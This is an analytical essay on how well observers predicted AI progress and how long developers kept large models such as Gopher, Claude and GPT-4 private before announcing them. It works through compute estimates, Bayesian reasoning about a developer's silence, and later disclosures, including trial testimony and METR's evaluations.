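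Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, described by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts of benchmark scores in a later survey were mostly close. The large errors of 2022 may therefore reflect a year of unusually rapid change more than a lasting bias.

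### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding

The people best placed to forecast a model's abilities were its developers. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on a private collection of code shortly after the training run began, by fitting a power law with a floor to much smaller models trained in the same way. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI then tried the harder step, for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer marks by running the answers. It used this formula:

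average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem in 10 per cent of attempts and a model with ten times the compute solves it in 20 per cent. The negative logarithms of these pass rates are 2.30 and 1.61, a fall of 30 per cent. Under the formula, the negative logarithm falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in compute, so models with 100 and 1,000 times the small model's compute would solve the problem in 32 and 46 per cent of attempts.

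OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval results before training ended, using only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. For the group it plotted, the formula predicted GPT-4's result very closely. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

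The report's abstract says that the smaller models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The passage on coding says they used "at most 1,000×" less, which taken literally would allow larger models. On either reading, OpenAI had predicted an ability across about three orders of magnitude of compute, a much larger gap than the tenfold steps in Epoch AI's main test.

This supports the Stanford group's argument, since a measure that counts partial success over many attempts changed smoothly. It is weaker evidence about sudden abilities in general, because the formula does not work for problems that a small model never solves, and OpenAI left such problems out of the fit. OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend in smaller models did not predict GPT-4's result. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when it already knows the outcome.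 Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Outsiders could not have made the coding forecast because they had neither a figure for GPT-4's compute nor a family of small models trained with OpenAI's methods. OpenAI published the result only when it released GPT-4.

### Branwen's forecasts of May 2022

In May 2022 Branwen published a list of expectations for the next two years in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, and later added notes on how some had turned out.

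| Forecast | Branwen's later note |
|---|---|
| Large companies will fear bad publicity too much to give skilled users direct access to their models | "the most important wrong prediction" |
| PaLM will remain the largest dense Transformer by parameter count | none |
| Someone will build a good music generator | the start-ups Suno and Udio did, and faced lawsuits |
| Neural networks will take over from older methods on tables of data | largely true |
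| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | not yet proven, and researchers have mostly dropped the question |
| Simple networks without attention may replace Transformers | still plausible, but inferior so far and not in practical use |
| At least one surprise will arrive from nowhere | probably ChatGPT |

This grading is lenient because Branwen gave the forecasts no probabilities, chose which ones to annotate, and worded some so loosely that almost any outcome would fit.

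The forecast that parameter counts would stop growing quickly rested on the Chinchilla result. It followed most directly from public evidence of scale, and it seems to have been right. According to figures leaked to CNBC, Google's PaLM 2 of 2023 had 340 billion parameters, 200 billion fewer than PaLM, and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters. But some developers no longer publish parameter counts, so the forecast can be checked only for models whose size outsiders know.

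Branwen's mistaken forecast was that companies would use large models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and leave the striking products to start-ups. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by Branwen's account its popularity panicked the larger firms into releasing their own. Branwen did not much regret the error, since nobody, even at OpenAI, had foreseen how many people would want a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient interface.

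## What observers inferred when no larger model appeared

People could check forecasts like Branwen's only when a developer published something. For about a year after GPT-3, no other company announced a dense model of similar size, and OpenAI said little publicly about a successor until 2023. Some observers concluded that nobody had trained a larger model, while others suspected that someone had and was keeping it private.

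### The argument of July and August 2020

On 27 July 2020 Andy Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. He used "overhang" to mean a period when developers could already build a far more capable system but haven't realised it. Jones thought GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects 100 times larger within months.

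The argument was mostly about money. Jones added a guess of $10 million for salaries to the estimated $5 million for GPT-3's compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so any of them could have paid for GPT-3 with less than 0.04 per cent of a year's budget. Jones thought even $1 billion for a model 100 times larger was plausible, given that Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product further from the market.

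One reader found this hard to reconcile with the lack of news. Google had invented the Transformer, and GPT-2 had already drawn attention in 2019, so the reader asked what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training such models in private. A company close to building very powerful AI would have commercial and safety reasons not to announce it. The reader also wondered whether engineers had to learn to train a 100-billion-parameter model before they could train a trillion-parameter one.

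Branwen answered that Google Brain and DeepMind had no such models because they did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. In Branwen's account, Google Brain was too practical to gamble on an expensive idea, and had built GShard mostly because it expected to use something like it in Google Translate. DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide, and spent heavily only when someone had found a design that scaled for a particular problem, as with its game-playing systems. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff, so it was betting on an idea that its rivals rejected. Branwen wrote that these rivals could easily have afforded to copy OpenAI but lacked the conviction.

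Other readers weren't sure that Google was making a mistake. One didn't see what Google would use GPT-3 for, and doubted that many people there could approve a $15 million bill. Someone replied that such a model could summarise web pages and advertisements for Google's existing systems, which might be worth billions. Another reader would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter Google model that year. Google published one, Switch-C, in January 2021, but it was sparse and took less compute to train than GPT-3.

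In August the discussion turned to how far behind OpenAI the others would be. One participant argued that every large company saw the advantages of bigger models. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. The participant expected such companies to keep scaling up with each paper and to be a few years behind at most.

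Branwen replied that a few years could decide who got there first, and that organisations often ignore an obvious improvement for much longer. In Branwen's view, an organisation tries a large scaling experiment only if its resources multiplied by its fanaticism pass some threshold. Many companies could have trained a network like AlexNet years before 2012, but nobody did until the hardware cost about $1,000. Branwen also pointed out that in the 86 days since OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a new model even as large as Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, except for GShard, which was sparse.

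Eighty-six days was little time for a rival to respond. Meta later needed about 78 days to build its copy of GPT-3, even with better chips and OpenAI's paper as a guide. A rival that started the day the GPT-3 paper appeared and worked as fast as Meta would have finished on 14 August, eight days before Branwen's comment, and would still have had to test the model and write a paper. The lack of announcements was therefore almost no evidence about whether GPT-3 had changed anyone's mind, and at best weak evidence on the reader's original question of whether someone already had a large model.

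Branwen was probably right that neither lab had a larger model in August 2020, since DeepMind did not finish training Gopher until December. But his explanation was wrong about DeepMind, which, according to Geoffrey Irving, was already scaling up its language models before GPT-3.

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out to Jones that nobody had publicised a project with anything like 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones conceded that the post now seemed shrill and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Jones still thought a tenfold increase within 18 months was possible, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely. By the end of 2021, the largest dense model publicly described had used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Jones still thought companies could afford far larger projects, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled the budgets.

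### Six explanations for the same silence

Participants in these discussions offered several reasons why a developer might announce nothing. The right-hand column lists further evidence that would favour each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The developer's leaders do not believe in scaling | Staff dismiss larger models in talks and papers; the company hires for other approaches; researchers who do believe in scaling leave |
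| Too little money or too few chips | Staff complain of waiting for chips; the group looks for grants or sponsors |
| Technical obstacles | The company advertises for engineers who can split models between machines; staff later describe failed runs |
| Commercial secrecy | The company buys far more chips than its published work needs; well-known researchers stop publishing; products improve with no paper to explain why |
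| Fear of misuse | Staff talk about misuse; outsiders test a model under confidentiality agreements |
| Slow publishing | Papers give training dates many months old; staff mention finished work that has not appeared |

Branwen supported the first explanation with the research other labs published and the criticism that met each new OpenAI model. Both are slow to reflect a change of mind inside a company. In 2022 Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020. Meta's position was less clear, because it was investing in a large new GPU cluster while Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, scoffed at scaling.

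By Jones's figures, lack of money could explain a university's silence but not Google's. Chip purchases would have revealed only very large projects. Jones estimated that training GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, which a company could do in a year with $5 million worth of V100 chips. Those chips would have made up about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a secret copy of GPT-3 would not have stood out. A model 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's supply. Even then, Nvidia's figures would not have covered Google, which made its own chips. The general shortage of GPUs also made a surge in demand hard to interpret. Branwen noted in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that, as late as May 2022, many researchers had never got hold of an A100 and still relied on V100s, a chip from five years earlier.

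The technical obstacles apply mainly to models much larger than GPT-3. Jones thought that connecting 500,000 V100s might be a serious problem, and that engineers might need more than a few months to test ways around it. The published scaling laws were also due to break down at less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones was less worried about finding enough text, because a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that. Running such a model might cost $2 per page of output, compared with a fifth of a cent for GPT-3, but Jones still considered that cheap. None of this explains why a rich company would lack a model of GPT-3's size, since OpenAI had already built one.

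Commercial secrecy is more plausible for a company that can use a model internally, as Google could in search. However, Google had announced that it used BERT in search, so it did not hide every language model it found useful.

Fear of misuse seems a weaker explanation for complete silence. When OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be misused, it announced the model but held back the weights. A developer with the same worry could do the same, unless it also feared that the announcement would encourage rivals.

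A developer may publish slowly without any special motive, and slow publishing can occur alongside any of the other explanations. Observers then have to estimate how long the developer is likely to take to publish.

### What a period of silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer in terms of two numbers. Let p be the chance an observer initially gives to the existence of a hidden model. Let d be the chance that such a model, if it existed, would be public by now. If no model exists, silence is certain. So:

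chance of a hidden model after silence = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 30 per cent chance that a developer has finished a larger model without announcing it, and a 20 per cent chance that the developer would announce such a model within three months. Out of 1,000 such situations, 300 contain a hidden model, and the developer announces it within three months in 60 of those. If no announcement appears, that leaves 240 situations with a hidden model and 700 without one. The chance that a hidden model exists is therefore 240 out of 940, or about 26 per cent.

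Suppose 18 months have passed, and the observer thinks there was a 90 per cent chance that a developer with such a model would have announced it by then. Only 30 of the 300 hidden models would still be hidden, alongside the same 700 situations with no model. The chance that a hidden model exists falls to 30 out of 730, or about 4 per cent.

The table adds two more invented cases, both starting from 30 per cent.

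| Length of silence | Assumed chance that the model would be public by then | Chance that a hidden model exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 26% |
| 18 months, developer publishes fairly promptly | 90% | 4% |
| 18 months, developer is slow to publish | 30% | 23% |
| Any length, developer never publishes | 0% | 30% |

The two observers in the middle rows start from the same belief and see the same 18 months of silence, so the difference between 4 and 23 per cent comes entirely from the disclosure lag they assume. In the last row, silence has no effect. One reader of Jones's post guessed from public talks that Tesla was already spending well over $10 million on a training run. Branwen replied that Tesla published nothing, so its silence was no evidence against the guess.

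The starting probability matters too. An observer who starts at 60 per cent ends at 55 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second. People could use budgets and motives to argue about the starting probability, but in 2020 they had almost no data on the lag.

The first evidence of the lag between training and publication was misleading. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues gave the date of Google's Switch Transformer run, which implied a lag of two or three months. Observers can measure short lags sooner than long ones, so the earliest figures tend to be the shortest. Anyone who treated two or three months as typical would have taken a year's silence as near proof that no hidden model existed, even though DeepMind already had Gopher by then.

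The calculation also depends on when training ended, which outsiders don't know, because the lag before release starts then and not at the previous release. Two years without a successor to GPT-3 is good evidence that none was finished 20 months ago, but almost no evidence that none was finished last month.

### Guesses about GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so some people expected GPT-4 in 2021. Between June and September 2021, Metaculus forecasters' median answer to *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) was 21 August 2022. That was 27 months after GPT-3, compared with the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but still nearly seven months too early. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous.

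Around this time, Andrew Feldman, the head of the chipmaker Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not appear for several years, citing conversations with OpenAI. A dense model of that size would have 571 times GPT-3's parameters. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, training the larger model on the same amount of text would have cost nearly $3 billion, which gave outsiders some reason to doubt the figure. Nvidia had also spoken of models with 100 trillion parameters. Branwen thought Nvidia probably meant sparse models, and urged people to stop discussing parameters and count compute instead.

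Better information came from Altman. JoshuaFox (2021), in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*, had invited readers to an online question session with him on 5 September 2021. About 250 people attended, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, an article about the session, which reported these remarks:

- GPT-4 would be a text-only model, like GPT-3.
- It would probably not be much larger than GPT-3, but would need significantly more computing power.
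- Progress would come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning.
- It would read more text at once than GPT-3, which could handle 2,048 tokens.
- A model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off, and OpenAI was not aiming for that with GPT-4.
- The team was concentrating on Codex, its model for writing code. Sales of GPT-3 and Codex were profitable but could not pay for the next generation of models.

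The second remark was the most informative. By the 6ND rule, a dense model of about the same size can use much more training compute only if it processes much more text. Six months before DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, a careful listener could have inferred that OpenAI no longer thought GPT-3's ratio of text to parameters was right.

However, this evidence was secondhand. Nobody had recorded the session. One attendee posted notes on LessWrong, then removed them at the request of Altman, who had wanted a more private conversation. The Decoder worked from those notes and warned readers not to treat the remarks as an official announcement. Another attendee complained that the notes badly misrepresented Altman, partly by turning hedged answers into flat claims. This critic disputed the notes' account of GPT-5, in which Altman said that it might pass the Turing test, a test of whether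 a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but that this was probably not worth the effort. The critic remembered him saying that OpenAI could manage it with a lot of work and did not plan to try. The two versions are close, which suggests that the notes were fairly accurate about what Altman said but unreliable about how confident he was. At least one remark turned out not to be true of GPT-4, which could take images as well as text as input when OpenAI announced it in 2023.

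A year later, in late 2022, someone on another forum asked whether OpenAI had gone quiet because it was stuck, or because it had made extreme progress and was hiding it to avoid speeding up a race. A reply offered more ordinary explanations. It said the image generator DALL-E and OpenAI's coding tools had taken up much of the company's attention. GPT-3 was expensive to run and had sold less widely than people expected, so a model ten times larger looked less attractive. Several competitors had models of similar size, so having the largest carried less prestige, and OpenAI's work on training models to follow instructions was harder for rivals to copy than model size.

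The same reply gave the hidden-breakthrough theory a low probability, because OpenAI would have had to keep an extraordinary model out of its products for years without anyone leaking it. Changes of plan or management, or plain dysfunction, would produce the same silence much more easily. This reasoning is sound for a breakthrough kept secret for years, but it doesn't apply to what had actually happened, which was that OpenAI had recently finished a model and was still testing it. The belief that OpenAI lacked interest in a larger model was also wrong.

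Others pointed out that the silence was not complete. *‘GPT-4’ directory*, Branwen's list of links, includes a post from 27 August 2022 in which Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, wrote that GPT-4 was about to show that simply adding more layers to a network works, though he thought there were better routes. On 11 November, *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (Romero, 2022) reported that OpenAI had been nearly silent for two years, but that several sources now said the model was almost ready and would come out between December and February. On 22 November, another user posted that several people who had used GPT-4 found it "uncanny how good it is".

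The invented numbers fit the case of GPT-4 fairly well. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, so by late November it had been hidden for about three months. An observer who started with a 30 per cent estimate that such a model existed would have lowered it only to 26 per cent because of the silence. Suppose the observer also thought that rumours from people claiming to know users of the model had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if it existed and a 10 per cent chance if it did not. The estimate would then rise to 67 per cent. These two probabilities are also invented, and the rumours may have shared a source, so it would be wrong to apply the increase separately for each rumour.

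Metaculus opened a new question, *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022), on 27 December 2022. The last median forecast was 18 March 2023, four days after the actual announcement. By the time of that forecast, Microsoft's German branch had said that GPT-4 was coming the following week, so the forecasters' accuracy mostly reflects leaked information.

### Secret state projects

The lack of public evidence revealed least about governments. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secretly tried to build GPT-3-like models, but he knew of no such project. He saw reasons to doubt it, since states seemed to prefer paying organisations that already had the skills. France had sponsored BLOOM, and he interpreted PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan in China the same way. He also thought governments would find it harder than companies to recruit the best researchers. He was highly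 uncertain, however, because he expected agencies to be more secretive than other developers.

The usual argument against the existence of secret projects is that large projects leak. Its strength depends on how many people know about the project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. A project known to 250 people would then have a 99 per cent chance of leaking, and one known to 25 people a 40 per cent chance. Cottier estimates that the core teams behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B had 25 and 11 people, so a model on that scale does not need a large team, though people outside the team would know about the computers.

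The GPT-4 rumours are weaker evidence than they seem that a larger secret model would have leaked. Some came from people who knew users of the model, and an agency building one for its own use would have no customers or outside testers to talk. Insiders can also be discreet. DeepMind kept Gopher from the public for a year, and one participant in a forecasting contest knew GPT-4's exam score many months early and declined to forecast it. A list of known leaks also makes secrets look harder to keep than they are, because nobody can count the projects that never leaked.

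In 2022, China in particular worried Branwen. *Scaling hypothesis revisited* mentions signs that Chinese research was "going stealth" and that the country had begun to conceal exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations a second. Running at a third of that speed, such a machine would finish a run of GPT-3's size in 11 days. Branwen still thought China was probably overrated, because its published models had generally been underwhelming and its government was damaging its own technology industry. Published models are reasonable evidence of Chinese researchers' general skill, but they cannot rule out a better unpublished model.

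## What later disclosures showed about hidden training runs

Developers have since given dates for several models they kept private before 2023. With those dates, people can measure how far public evidence lagged behind the work and check the guesses observers made at the time.

### How long developers kept five models private

The table compares the date each training run ended with the date of the first public confirmation that the model existed. The dates vary in reliability, so the last column gives the basis for each end-of-training date.

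| Model | End of training | First public confirmation | Disclosure lag | First outside access | Basis for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | before 28 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | unknown | June 2020, private trial of the API | date of OpenAI's paper |
| Gopher | December 2020 | 8 December 2021 | about 12 months | none offered | DeepMind |
| PaLM | perhaps late 2021 | April 2022 | perhaps 4 to 5 months | none at the announcement | inferred from Cottier's estimate |
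| Claude, first version | spring 2022 | 8 March 2023 at the latest | 9 to 12 months | closed beta, by March 2023 (press report) | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months | selected testers first, customers in March 2023 | OpenAI's system card |

The PaLM entry is the weakest. Cottier estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, but Google announced PaLM 22 months after the GPT-3 paper. He presumably counted to when the model existed, which would be around November 2021.

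Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022. Anthropic decided to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. According to a log kept by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), the company released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reports that access was still limited to a closed beta.

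In 2021, the only lag outsiders had a figure for was that of Google's Switch Transformer, at two or three months. Every lag in the table that can be estimated is longer.

### Gopher and the guess of July 2020

*Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) introduced Gopher in December 2021, together with a study of the risks of language models and a more efficient design. It did not mention that the model was a year old. A careful reader could have suspected this from the accompanying paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which dated its text collection to November 2020.

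Preparing the collection probably took DeepMind several months, so the project was likely under way by July 2020. The collection held 2.35 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. DeepMind had filtered it for quality, removed duplicates and test questions, and tuned the mixture of sources to improve the finished model's scores. DeepMind trained Gopher on only about an eighth of the collection, so a shortage of text was not the reason it gave the model too little.

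In July 2020 Branwen had made three claims to explain why Google and DeepMind had no such model, and some have held up better than others.

| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab had a model like GPT-3 | DeepMind finished Gopher five months later, and no earlier model of that size has come to light | probably right |
| Their leaders did not believe in scaling | Irving's account of DeepMind contradicts this; Turc's account of Google partly fits it | wrong about DeepMind, partly right about Google |
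| They would not admit the mistake and try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late | DeepMind had a larger model within five months, and Google announced PaLM within two years | wrong about research, arguable about products |

The first claim was correct but would have helped a forecaster little. Anyone who accepted the explanation would have expected DeepMind to go years without a large model and taken its silence through 2021 as confirmation. Someone who thought DeepMind was only a few months behind would have expected roughly what happened.

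In 2020, Branwen also said to watch whether organisations beyond the usual developers started training large models. Four had done so by the end of 2021, starting with Naver. This was better evidence that belief in scaling had spread than anything DeepMind published in that period.

By May 2022 Branwen had revised the account. DeepMind had moved towards scaling fairly quickly, judging by when it had apparently started Gopher, and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. Branwen now thought management was the larger constraint, since both labs seemed unable to ship public products and researchers were leaving for start-ups. Branwen added that the labs' shift towards scaling was no great surprise, given the results that kept arriving after GPT-3. This is too generous to the original argument, because in 2020 Branwen had called the rivals too hidebound to change course in time. The point about products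 held up better, since the larger companies had nothing like ChatGPT on the market when OpenAI released it.

Because DeepMind did not disclose Gopher when it finished training, the public record also understated progress. The results DeepMind later published showed that Gopher beat the best previously announced language models on 100 of the 124 tasks with comparable scores. Those models included Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, which their developers had announced eight and ten months after Gopher finished training. On a set of reading questions from high-school exams, Gopher scored 71.6 per cent and Megatron-Turing NLG 47.9, although the Microsoft and Nvidia model had nearly twice as many parameters.

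Some readers in December 2021 noticed Gopher's training date and asked whether its lead over GPT-3 was a sudden jump. Others replied that two models are not a trend, and that if DeepMind had released Gopher a day before GPT-3, GPT-3 would never have held the record. The rise from GPT-3's MMLU score to Gopher's took 18 months by announcement dates, but DeepMind had a model capable of the higher score seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

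### What "finished training" meant for GPT-4

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's precautions. In it, OpenAI wrote that the model had "finished training in August of 2022" and that staff had been testing and improving it since.

Readers were surprised to learn that GPT-4 had already existed for about three months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model. People who judged the state of the art by ChatGPT in late 2022, or asked on forums whether OpenAI was stuck, were looking at technology the company had already surpassed.

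OpenAI did not say explicitly which stage of GPT-4's training ended in August. It first trained the model to predict text (pre-training), then fine-tuned it using people's judgements of its answers. One reader asked whether the model released in March had exactly the same weights as the one from August. Another thought that pre-training ended in August and fine-tuning came afterwards. The second reading is likelier, since OpenAI described improving the model after that date.

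The ambiguity matters less than it seems for judging how far ahead OpenAI was. The pre-trained and fine-tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pre-training. Most of that ability therefore probably existed in August 2022. When OpenAI reported GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4 per cent in March 2023, the best outside result it listed was still only 75.2 per cent, from a model tuned for such questions.

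*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of GPT-4's training as 90 to 100 days. If training ended in August 2022, it began between late April and early June. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training started, so it had a good idea of how well the model would predict text about nine or ten months before the public heard of it. When Steinhardt published his second round of forecasts in July 2022, OpenAI was already training the model that would set the next MMLU record.

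### The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave

OpenAI wrote that it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4. The gap between the end of training in August 2022 and the launch on 14 March 2023 was between six and a half and seven and a half months. OpenAI may have counted calendar months, or some of the work may have begun before training ended.

OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-4 partly for safety testing and partly because it was concerned that the launch would speed up a race between developers. It recruited forecasters to estimate how different ways of releasing the model would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 less than GPT-3 would both reduce it. On publicity, OpenAI replied that recent launches had shown that a quiet release does little good when the public can try striking new abilities.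 It did not explain why it decided against waiting another six months.

One reader observed that the same statement would have fit a twelve-month delay equally well. Outsiders could not tell from it how much of the delay the tests required and how much came from concern about a race. The statement is also a company's account of its own caution, published on the day it launched the product.

Anthropic has given two reasons for holding back Claude. In March 2023 it wrote that it had put safety research first and was now releasing the model because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. In 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. The two reasons are compatible, but Amodei gave his after ChatGPT had shown how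 valuable an early launch could be, and it is the more flattering explanation for Anthropic having missed that opportunity.

Both companies said that fear of encouraging rivals had influenced them, which helps explain why a developer might stay completely silent. Fear of misuse alone explained this poorly.

Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. An outsider who knew this policy in 2022 should have inferred almost nothing from a year without news of a large Anthropic model.

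### Estimating GPT-4's training compute

OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not use the 6ND rule and had to work from what they could learn about the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the chips OpenAI used and how long the run lasted.

People had tried the same calculation soon after the announcement. By rumour, OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. One reader assumed 300 trillion operations per second for each chip, half of peak speed and 90 days of training:

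25,000 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.5 × (90 × 86,400) = 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Another reader thought the run could have lasted about five months, which gives 4.9 × 10^25 operations under the same assumptions. The later figure of 90 to 100 days supports the shorter estimate. The next table shows how much the result changes with the other inputs, using the A100's listed peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

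| Chips | Days | Share of peak speed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 90 | 30% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 25,000 | 95 | 33% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 25,000 | 100 | 50% | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 15,000 | 95 | 33% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's figure therefore matches the rumoured machine running at about a third of its peak speed, near the low end of the typical range for large runs. If the chip count and the dates are right, the total cannot exceed 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is what the chips would have done in 100 days at peak speed. The chip count is the weakest input, because OpenAI's report did not confirm it and any error in it changes the result proportionally.

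Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, a grade between high-precision and speculative, in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its wider database labels the estimate speculative, the lowest grade, which allows for a much larger error. If the rumour about the machine is accurate, the true value is probably within a factor of two or so of the estimate, but otherwise it is unknown.

Hardware details still helped in estimating training compute. When Epoch AI tested its fallback method, which infers compute from benchmark scores, on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2.

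### The frontier with the hidden runs included

These dates and estimates let us compare the largest dense language model anyone had announced with the largest any developer had finished. The 6ND rule gives PaLM's compute from its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens.

| Date | Largest announced | Largest now known to have been finished | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Gopher, 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
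| December 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 8.6 × 10^23 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24, if Google had finished it by then | 2.9 |
| September 2022 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 |

Gopher was never the largest publicly announced training run, because Microsoft and Nvidia had already described a larger one when DeepMind announced it. An outsider who relied on published models in early 2021 would have misidentified the leader but been only modestly wrong about the scale.

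The error in late 2022 was much larger. From August 2022 until March 2023, the largest publicly known training run was about an eighth the size of the largest actual run. Using the low and high estimates for 25,000 chips, the actual run would be 7 or 13 times as large as the public one, so the conclusion does not depend much on the details of the run.

The choice of date also affects the estimated growth rate. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.5 times a year between the two announcements. Dating GPT-4 to the end of its training in August 2022 raises the rate to 6.7 times a year. That figure is an upper limit, because GPT-3 also finished training before its announcement, though nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when.

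Epoch AI was right to warn about publication dates, but a forecaster in 2022 could not have used the warning to adjust the chart. That would have required knowing that the leading developer would wait about seven months to publish and that its next run was eight times larger than any other.

### Money and compute in the OpenAI trial

Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, heard in 2026, showed how the company's founders had discussed compute in private years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charitable purpose he had helped to fund. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case without a verdict on the merits.

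After OpenAI's system beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2 in 2017, discussions began about setting up a company that could raise money more easily than a charity, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. Sam Altman testified that Musk reacted to the win by saying they needed to find much more capital. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the jury that they had realised that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". In a 2018 email, Musk wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

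This supports the part of Branwen's account about OpenAI, whose leaders were convinced of the importance of compute well before outsiders could see evidence of it in a large language model. The testimony also partly supports the idea that disbelief held back bigger companies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that when he was deciding whether to fund OpenAI, most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of its claims. He was explaining an investment that had turned out well, so he had some reason to stress how bold it was.

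Musk's 2018 email overstated how large training runs would be over the next few years. Two years later, GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $33 million to train. Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, still well short of billions. Musk was right that spending would rise, but several years early. OpenAI's smaller claim to Microsoft, that more data and computing power would make its systems far more capable, was the better forecast.

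Outsiders at the time could see funding more easily than training runs. They could have inferred from Microsoft's $1 billion investment that OpenAI expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, but not when it would spend the money.

### Evaluators with inside access

In March 2023 OpenAI planned to give further technical details about its private models to third parties who could advise it on how much to publish, and Anthropic planned to let an independent organisation evaluate the capabilities and safety of its own.

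According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Berkeley non-profit, which tests AI systems, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on risks from frontier AI. It also had private information on how the companies used these models.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment listed three unreleased models by codename. Anthropic had finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

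The public therefore learned of these models within about four months, without having to infer their existence from chip orders or rumours. The delay was seven months for GPT-4 and about a year for Gopher.

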